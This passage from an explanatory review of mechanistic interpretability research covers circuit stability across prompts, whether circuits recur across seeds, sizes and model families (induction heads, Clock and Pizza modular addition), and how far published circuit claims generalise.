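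The most important difference between the studies is probably that Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Suppose one template uses edges 1 to 100 and another uses edges 101 to 200. Circuits for single prompts from the two templates would have an overlap of 0. But if two datasets each contained both templates in equal numbers, their averaged circuits could both contain edges 1 to 200, an overlap of 1. If the reworded datasets contained similar mixtures of sentence patterns, averaging would have hidden any differences between the circuits for those patterns.

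The studies also changed the prompts to different degrees. The agreement templates differ in grammatical structure, which can change the noun that the verb must agree with, whereas a paraphrase may replace only a few words. Subject-verb agreement, the task with near-zero overlap, is the one that Méloux and colleagues did not reword.

The comparison also does not show that rewording is less disruptive than resampling, because the circuits in the two experiments differed in quality too. Both studies can therefore be right, because averages over similar mixtures may be stable even though the model handles individual templates differently.

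### A circuit that worked where its algorithm should fail

The hand-built indirect object circuit, by contrast, worked on prompts that it should not have been able to handle. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the words "Mary was happy" into the usual prompt, after the trip to the store and before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has none left. GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. The researchers also tried a version with a third "Mary". The table shows the average logit difference, where a positive value favours the right name.

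| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model performed worse with each repetition of "Mary", but the original circuit did not. On the last set of prompts, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the full model's.

The ablation explains why. The original circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and its duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John". The test replaces information from all other positions with averages, so the circuit detects the repetition of "John" but not of "Mary", and therefore always rejects "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the subject's second occurrence. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated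 "Mary" and the second "John" in the intact model, but strongly favours "John" in the isolated circuit.

The researchers then restored the matching edges from each repeated "Mary", ten at a time. The extended circuits reached 77% and 79% of the full model's logit difference, so they reproduced both the model's difficulty and its success. A new search with path patching identified the same 26 heads.

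Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads do generalise, but the original set of connections failed to match the model, and the stated algorithm cannot explain how the model still finds the answer. The researchers found that two S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the intact model, and that head 2.2 favours whichever name appears first. These findings offer clues, but the researchers left a full explanation to later work.

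The warning sign of the flaw was that the circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. The circuit's accuracy alone would not have revealed the flaw, since the circuit was nearly always right. The standard prompts could not have revealed it either, because they repeat only one name.

### Telling a new mechanism from a new selection of edges

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit for condition A and another for condition B, and the two circuits share few edges. The study of common and rare words by Bayat Makou and colleagues is the basis for a four-step check.

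1. Repeat the extraction. Find at least three circuits per condition, each from fresh prompts, to see whether circuits differ more between the conditions than within them.
2. Test transfer in both directions. Run every circuit on held-out prompts from both conditions, keeping only the selected edges. Compare each score with that of a repeated extraction from the target condition, which shows how much of a drop to expect from instability alone.
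3. Exchange internal activations. Copy an activation from an A prompt into a B prompt with a different answer, and the other way round. If the output follows the copied activation as reliably as it does within a condition, the two conditions probably represent the information in a compatible form at that point.
4. Include a known difference. Run the same tests on two conditions that definitely use different mechanisms, to check that the tests can tell them apart.

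Each transfer result has a natural interpretation and at least one alternative.

| Transfer result | Natural interpretation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on both conditions | One mechanism, with different edges selected | Each circuit contains both mechanisms |
| Only one circuit works on both | One condition needs extra computation | The other circuit is incomplete |
| Neither works on the other condition | Different mechanisms | Both circuits leave out shared edges, or the ablation adds misleading information |

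The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding is an example of the first alternative, since it worked on both tasks by combining edges from the circuits for each. Checking where each edge came from showed this. Nainani and colleagues' result is a reason to compare the circuit's output with the full model's as well as with the right answer, because a circuit can seem to transfer when the ablation has made the task easier.

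Swapping activations between prompts can help settle whether GPT-2 small uses the same mechanism for both name orders. If the S-inhibition heads only pass on a position, copying their output between sentences with opposite name orders should make the model choose the wrong name. If each order has its own incompatible mechanism, the copied signal should have little consistent effect. The 2022 patching experiments favour a shared position signal, because reversing the position alone had a large effect on the answer. Such tests are less informative near the output, where the model may already have computed the answer.

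The evidence for template-specific mechanisms does not yet meet this standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not run transfer tests. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlaps between circuits. Rai and colleagues tested transfer in both directions and included different tasks as a known difference, so the seven cases where transfer failed both ways are the best candidates for separate mechanisms.

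### Whether stable circuits predict generalisation

If a model uses one procedure throughout a task, it might also be more likely to succeed on new versions of that task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea with what the paper calls soft circuits. A soft circuit has no cut-off. It gives every edge a score, defined as the average change in a performance measure when that edge is ablated:

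score of edge e = average of (measure without e − measure with the full model).

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranked all the edges by their score in each and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the lowest average is used.

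Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. With a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, but with a threshold of 0.4 they all formed one. At 0.6, sums in which the first number was longer belonged to a different family from sums in which the second was longer, although the order of the numbers does not change the answer. The order also affected the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

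A second experiment, on logical expressions in the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5, showed that stability is not always desirable. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", parentheses never change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but without a similar fall in accuracy. Researchers therefore need to know whether two subtasks should use the same procedure before they treat a change of circuit as a warning.

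Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step improved their accuracy and circuit stability on questions about sport. The subtasks in that experiment were random portions of one dataset, so the stability score measured sampling variation rather than consistency across different kinds of question.

The results show that unstable circuits and uneven performance can occur together, but not that instability causes the failures. Poor performance could instead cause the instability, because edge scores depend on how ablation changes performance, and a model close to guessing may produce weak and noisy scores. A stronger test would measure stability on some subtasks and use it to predict accuracy on others the researcher had not yet examined.

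## Whether circuits recur across seeds, sizes and model families

Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so two networks could work in exactly the same way even if none of their corresponding heads share a number. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the same circuit before asking whether it recurs.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers identify the same cell types in different animals even though biological circuits vary.

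Induction heads are Trott's main example. If "Lake Como" occurs early in a text and "Lake" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of "Como". This depends on an earlier head, called a previous token head, which stores at the position of "Como" the information that the preceding word was "Lake". When "Lake" reappears, the induction head uses this information to attend to "Como" and copy it.

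| Kind of correspondence | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do components in both models do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth? | Similar relative depth |
| Development | Do they appear after a similar amount of training? | Yes |
| Relation | Do they connect to other components in the same way? | Yes, each works with a previous token head |
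| Configuration | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations? | Trott cites no evidence |

The entries are not all independent. An induction head is defined partly by its relation to a previous token head, so any head that meets the definition also meets the relational criterion.

Trott regards a shared function as the only strict requirement for calling two components the same, and the other four as ways to describe how similar the components are. Trott also suggests that induction heads recur so reliably because they operate on sequences of tokens, which are what a language model works with, and directly help to predict the next token. A category such as "indirect object" comes from human grammar, so there is less reason to expect every model to have a part devoted to it.

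### Comparing two models without explaining either

Checking for a shared function requires describing it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing the algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

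Nobody can list every possible implementation, so the test generates some. If a circuit is correct, changing the components outside it should leave the algorithm intact. Each round of the test uses two models, A and B.

1. Make two variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit.
2. Measure how far apart A's two variants are, by how accurately a linear map can turn the internal activations of each into those of the other.
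3. Measure the distance between a variant of A and a variant of B in the same way, and record whether A's own variants were at least as close to each other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with A and B swapped.

If A and B use the same algorithm, their variants should be mixed together, and a variant of A should be closer to its sibling only about half the time. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score called congruity:

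congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times, counting both directions, that the siblings were closer. Suppose that in 20 rounds the siblings are closer 12 times for A and 11 times for B. Then s/n is 23/20, or 1.15, and congruity is 0.85. If the siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

The formula can give perfect congruity when neither comparison comes out even. For example, if A's siblings were closer in all 20 rounds and B's in none, s/n would be 1. This could happen if the alterations barely affected A but badly disrupted B. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the problem.

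Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

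They also prove two limits on what activations can reveal. In simplified form, the lower limit is

difference between interpretations ≥ (difference between activations − slack) / (1 + sensitivity).

The slack covers imperfect measurements and differences in the two models' outputs. Sensitivity is how strongly the measured activations can respond to a small change in the circuit. A large enough difference in activations therefore guarantees a difference in interpretation. Similar activations are weaker evidence of a similar interpretation, and the two models could still differ in ways that matter. This is because the upper limit includes an extra term for how much the implementations of each algorithm can vary, and this term is large for an abstract description such as "sort the list, then check it".

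### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave the question its best-known form, the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. They had found the same kinds of detector, for curves and for changes in fine detail, in the early layers of many image models. In a passage that Trott quotes, they wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year.

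Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong universality from weak universality. Strong universality means the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They argue that if universality is false, the field should move from small models to automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. Trott replies that automation would not remove the need for a theory, because researchers would still have to describe how the thousands of circuits it discovered resemble one another.

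In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. They find less support for strong universality, which they define as internal representations converging on one shared form. Most of the evidence for it comes from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

### The same model trained from different seeds

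The narrowest comparison changes only the random seed. Trott studied nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data. To find heads that attend to the previous token, Trott measured each head's average attention from each token to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in training.

In every model, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the amount of training accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all seeds and sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

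The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, they showed only a modest tendency to appear in the middle layers. The results for location also changed when Trott instead compared each head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one, while those for timing stayed much the same.

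The models do agree in timing, but the measurement is coarse. The gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints double each time, so around the crucial period Trott could compare the models only at steps 512 and 1,000. Two seeds could develop these heads hundreds of steps apart and still appear to develop them at the same time. The training curves correlate at 0.99 on average within a size and 0.95 between sizes, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

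More importantly, Trott measured where heads attend but did not ablate them. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later components use, so the experiment shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not whether the heads affect the model's predictions in the same way.

### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Small networks trained on a single mathematical task allow a closer comparison, because researchers can try to explain the entire network. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that the networks used at least two different algorithms.

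Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour face, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°.

- **Clock** adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This step requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible.
- **Pizza** takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 it lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute.

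The algorithms give slightly different scores to each candidate answer c:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Sum on a 12-hour face | Answer | Clock score for the answer | Pizza score for the answer |
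|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 + 3 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on 9 + 3 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although the answer there is 2. Networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, and three circles together did so for 91%.

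Zhong and colleagues could move networks between the Pizza and Clock algorithms by changing the architecture. They blended ordinary attention with a fixed pattern that gives every position equal weight. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they tended to learn Clock.

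Even these two algorithms did not cover most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues classified only networks that arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left a detailed analysis of these to later work.

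Two later papers dispute the conclusion that networks learn different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is the one the sets have in common. McCracken and colleagues predict that the number of different circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and networks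 made only of MLP layers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the signals arriving at groups of neurons in the first MLP layer of a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the signals filled a flat disc, as the midpoints do in Pizza. If the first network had used Clock, its signals should have lain on the edge of a circle.

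The paper also proves that Clock cannot occur under certain conditions, one of which is that each neuron receives the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b. But Clock needs the two inputs to be multiplied, so this condition nearly rules it out by itself. The case against Clock therefore rests mainly on how well real neurons meet the condition. In one of the four architectures, where an MLP received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the signals did form a different shape. It was a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions instead of two.

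Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" should include. Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show that Clock and Pizza networks behave differently, since the score for the right answer depends much more on the gap between the inputs in Pizza networks than in Clock networks. The strategy that McCracken and colleagues describe allows for such differences. It is more likely to hold for a new network than either Clock or Pizza, but it gives less detail about how that network does its calculations.

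### Other group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining any two members of a set to give a third. Chughtai and colleagues studied several groups, including the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to output the one that results from performing both.

"A Toy Model of Universality" proposes an algorithm for combining two elements, a and b, of any finite group. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock algorithm.

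Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, known as irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them. In the main model, two sets explained 85% of the variation in the output logits. Which sets a network learned, how many it learned and in what order all varied with the random seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues considered this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

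McCracken and colleagues regard a later study by Stander and colleagues as a refutation of the shared algorithm. By their account, Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions as the earlier study but found a different mechanism, based on dividing the group into equal blocks called cosets. Since the training was the same, the disagreement is probably more about how to explain the networks than about differences between them. Non-identifiability is therefore a problem for universality too, because if several explanations fit one network, two teams can disagree about whether a second network matches it.

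### The same model during training, and at different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, the greater-than task and choosing a pronoun to match a name. They also measured how well models with up to 12 billion parameters performed these tasks.

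The important types of attention head appeared at similar times at every model size. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after two billion tokens of training, and name movers between two and eight billion. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at around the same time as induction heads. Performance on the tasks rose around when the heads appeared or shortly afterwards.

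Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 was gaining more of it. The model still performed the tasks as well as before.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained 160-million-parameter model identifies indirect objects. They then measured three steps of the process at earlier checkpoints and in larger models:

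- name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated words, act on the output
- S-inhibition heads steer the name movers
- induction heads and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads

For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the named heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the same target. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads acting on the output. It did not change suddenly when individual heads gained or lost a function.

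This is the best evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but the test was designed to confirm a known algorithm. The researchers began measuring only once every type of head was present, and at each checkpoint they selected heads that passed tests for the expected functions. A share of 50% also means that other components could contribute substantially, in ways that change over time. The researchers tracked the algorithm for only one of the four tasks.

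Circuits also differed between model sizes. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads for indirect objects. Larger models generally had circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits in larger models changed less from one checkpoint to another. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions overlapped less in larger Pythia models, but they compared edges across fresh sets of prompts, while Tigges and colleagues compared components across checkpoints. Both results could hold if a model kept using the same heads and MLP blocks while the extraction method returned different connections between them.

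All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, which could explain much of the agreement in timing. Tigges and colleagues argue that if models learn common patterns first, those trained on the same text should learn them in a similar order. They also warn that more complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Model families can differ in training data, architecture and training procedure all at once. The most detailed comparison between families uses the indirect object task. Pythia has name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, as GPT-2 small does, so much of the circuit found in GPT-2 small in 2022 recurs. But copy suppression heads, which correspond to the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, have opposite effects in the two models. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, while Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia.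 Both names already have high logits before these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

These heads have the same function in both families by Trott's criteria, since they suppress words that have already appeared. But their relation to the rest of the circuit and their effect on the answer differ between the families. A researcher who knew only that both models contain copy suppression heads could not predict the effect of removing them.

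Sun and Toneva applied their congruity test to the same task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes, using 200 sentences and ten variants of each model. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. They conclude that the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters share an interpretation, so a researcher could study the smaller model to understand the larger one.

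The result agrees with earlier work, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and another throughout Pythia. The agreement is only partly independent, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which components to alter. Models in the same family are also trained on the same text, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the task. Two pairs of models from different families broke the pattern for unknown reasons. Congruity was raised between Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia's 410-million-parameter model and GPT-2 small.

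A much smaller model can solve a version of the task differently. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained transformers without MLP blocks on sequences containing three names and two special markers. A single layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. One head raised the logits of both names roughly equally, and the other raised the right name's logit and lowered the wrong one's. For example, if each head changed each logit by 2, the right name would get 2 + 2 = 4 and the wrong one 2 − 2 = 0.

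This model has no chain of name movers and S-inhibition heads. Adhikari suggests that the circuit in GPT-2 small may be more complicated because that model must also do many other things. But the toy task is far easier. It had only six names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so the model never had to handle an unfamiliar example. The experiment shows that the task itself does not require the GPT-2 algorithm, but it provides little evidence about what other models trained on ordinary text will do.

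### Recent open-weight models

Studies of newer models often cover several families but do not always compare their circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. It then repeated the search using only the 3,076 prompt pairs suitable for all four models. Every model again had a circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. In three of the models, the new circuit had a Jaccard overlap of more than 0.83 with the circuit found using that model's own, larger dataset. In Qwen, the new circuit was smaller, but 8,594 of its 8,836 edges were also in the original circuit.

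Those overlaps compare two circuits in the same model. They are good evidence that the choice of prompts did not matter much, but they do not show that Llama and Qwen recognise animacy in the same way. Finding a faithful circuit in all four models is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the method can find a small set of edges that works in each model even if the edges do different things.

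Circuits made of whole components call for similar caution, because Li and Subramani found that they are hardly specific to their tasks. If circuits for unrelated tasks look alike within one model, similar circuits in two models may reflect what all transformers need for any task.

The depth at which something is found in one model seems to be a poor guide to where it will be in a model from another family. *What, Where, and How* (2026) looked for the layers in which code models represent program structure. It found them early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model, and concludes that the location is specific to each model. The study examined information detectable in activations, not circuits, but its result is a reason not to look for a known mechanism only at the depth where it was first found.

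### What has recurred and whether researchers have looked

The evidence is strongest for simple functions and weakest for exact arrangements.

| Kind of correspondence | Found again | Not found again |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Induction heads, successor heads and name movers in models of several sizes | The same algorithm for indirect objects in Adhikari's two-head model |
| Development | Similar timing across Pythia seeds and sizes | Stable jobs for individual heads later in training |
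| Relation | Most steps of the indirect object algorithm across Pythia sizes | The role of copy suppression heads in GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Position | A modest preference for middle layers among previous token heads | The same layer across seeds, or across code models |
| Configuration | Disc-shaped signals in three kinds of modular addition network | The same shape in a fourth kind, and the same matrices across seeds in other groups |

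The way researchers search could make recurring functions look more universal than they are. They usually test another model for a type of head that has already been described, and report whether any heads pass. A large model has hundreds of heads, so some may pass even if the model mainly solves the task in another way. Researchers would miss an unfamiliar mechanism because they would have no test for it.

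The search can also make circuits look less universal. Two models that work identically will look different if they are compared by head number or by edge, and attribution methods add further differences. Trott's results on position changed with the measure of attention, and Stander and colleagues reached a different explanation from Chughtai and colleagues for networks trained in the same way.

Missing comparisons are unlikely to explain every apparent failure of circuits to recur, because some differences have been measured. Copy suppression heads have opposite effects on the same task in GPT-2 and Pythia, and heads in Pythia gain and lose functions during training. But for many combinations of task and model, there is no comparison. The studies of seeds either measured attention in small models or trained networks on toy tasks, and the detailed comparisons of language model circuits cover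 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters and focus mostly on one task.

A more convincing search would start without a list of expected parts. One team could work out how a new model performs a task without using labels such as "name mover", and another could then judge whether the result matches the GPT-2 circuit. Repeating the analysis on several seeds of each model would show how much training runs of the same architecture differ, and a difference between families would have to exceed that baseline.

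## Judging whether a claim holds for one model, a class of models or all transformers

Most circuit studies examine one model on one family of prompts, but readers usually want to know whether the findings hold more broadly. Evidence for a claim about one model may provide very little support for a claim about a class of models, and testing individual models, however many, cannot prove a claim about all transformers.

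### How a local result comes to sound general

Wang and colleagues' main result is that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small keep 87% of the average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages. Each part of the shorter description "the circuit for indirect object identification in language models" overstates this result.

The phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification in language models" goes beyond the evidence in three ways. "The circuit" suggests that no other circuit would do, but the experiment showed only that one set of heads was enough. "Indirect object identification" could cover any sentence in which somebody gives something to somebody, but the templates cover only a few patterns with two names. "Language models" covers thousands of networks, but the experiment used only one, from 2019. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability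 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* compares this with psychology, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long made up too much of the evidence about people in general. The range of languages studied is also narrow, as *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still mostly limited to English.

The choice of tasks adds another bias. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because a simple procedure solves it, which is sensible for a first study. But if researchers try ten tasks, find a compact circuit for two and publish only those two, every published case will have a compact circuit even though most attempts failed. Published papers don't show how many tasks researchers tried and abandoned, so they are a poor guide to how often a behaviour has a compact circuit.

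### An audit of published claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined a related problem of overstatement: claims whose wording implies stronger causal evidence than the method provides. They used computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs.

| Rung | General question | Example for name mover head 9.6 |
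|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | Does the head's activation predict the model's answer? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does patching the head change the answer, on average, over the tested prompts? |
| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? | On a prompt that the model completed with "Mary", would it have chosen "John" if the head's output had been different? |

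Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not justify a claim on a higher one. Most circuit studies provide interventional evidence, but Joshi and colleagues place claims that a component is necessary, or that a circuit is the only one, on the higher, counterfactual rung.

Counterfactual claims, the top rung, are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time, but nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues reply that a true counterfactual also needs a model of what should stay fixed. This matters most for claims about abstract variables. For example, to work out what the network would have output if it had "believed" that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, a researcher has to decide which activations make up that belief and which should stay the same.

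The audit covered 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, a language model assigned one rung to the method and one to the wording, and recorded a gap if the wording ranked higher. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one rung in 76 of these, typically because a paper used patching and then wrote of "the circuit". It was two rungs in the other 23, as when a paper showed that a simple classifier could read information from a model's activations and concluded that the model "encodes" it. Of the five types of paper, those on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, at 64%. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, so the lack of space in abstracts does not explain the pattern.

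The percentage depends heavily on who classifies the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure for wording fell short of the study's target of 0.6, and all seven models chose the same rung for the wording of 34% of claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the annotator. Opus found a gap in 42% of claims with the fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the main annotation.

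The rate also depends on the coding rules. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper that used the phrase "the circuit" got no credit for mentioning elsewhere that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues removed the 12 gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. Their audit rules put "encodes", one of the most common verbs, on the counterfactual rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

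The audit is reasonable evidence that about half of the claims in this sample could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not show those claims are false. The 50 papers were also not a random sample of the field.

The ladder also measures the causal strength of a claim, not how widely it applies. The claim "Patching head 9.6 changes the answer in every language model" would show no gap between method and wording, since both concern interventions, even if the researchers had tested only one model. The checklist has a separate entry for scope, where authors state what a result applies to "and not beyond". One of its examples is subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, which excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks.

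### Evidence for a claim about one model

Even a claim about a single model should not depend on incidental details of the experiment. The basic check is to repeat the extraction, for example on bootstrap samples of the prompts, and report how much the circuits vary. Barez and colleagues recommend running a method under several random seeds and averaging the similarity of every pair of results. They also recommend testing whether small changes to the settings alter the result, and whether an intervention has the same effect on paraphrases of a prompt.

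Some of the variation comes from the hardware rather than the model or the prompts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested ways to detect interventions that produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Rerunning one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The paper therefore reports averages over many configurations instead of relying on individual runs.

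A claim also needs testing on varied prompts, because a component can pass several tests on one prompt and fail on another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes attention heads that met three common standards of evidence: ablating them harmed performance, their activations contained the relevant information, and restoring those activations repaired the answer on the same prompt. But moving the activations to a different prompt did not cleanly transfer the computation. The paper is careful to apply this result only to the heads tested. It reports that the result held for two versions of the task in a Qwen model and says that a failed experiment on Llama provides no evidence about other models.

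Because of non-identifiability, researchers also need to test the circuit against alternatives, such as a second circuit or a rival algorithm that makes different predictions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that papers often report a score such as faithfulness instead of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim. It recommends that researchers list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were wrong. For the indirect object circuit, one assumption is that replacing a head's output with an average removes information without adding a misleading signal.

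### Triangulation across languages

Translation is a demanding way to vary the prompts when testing a circuit in a multilingual model, because it changes nearly every token while keeping the meaning. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposed a rule for deciding whether to accept a circuit based on this kind of test.

One of Long's examples is translation into French, where a pronoun may have to be masculine, feminine or inclusive. The researcher writes a sentence in English, German and Spanish, keeping the content and the required gender the same, and then runs four kinds of test on the circuit.

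- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit should weaken the behaviour by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency.** Copying the circuit's activations from a sentence that requires a different gender should change the French pronoun accordingly.
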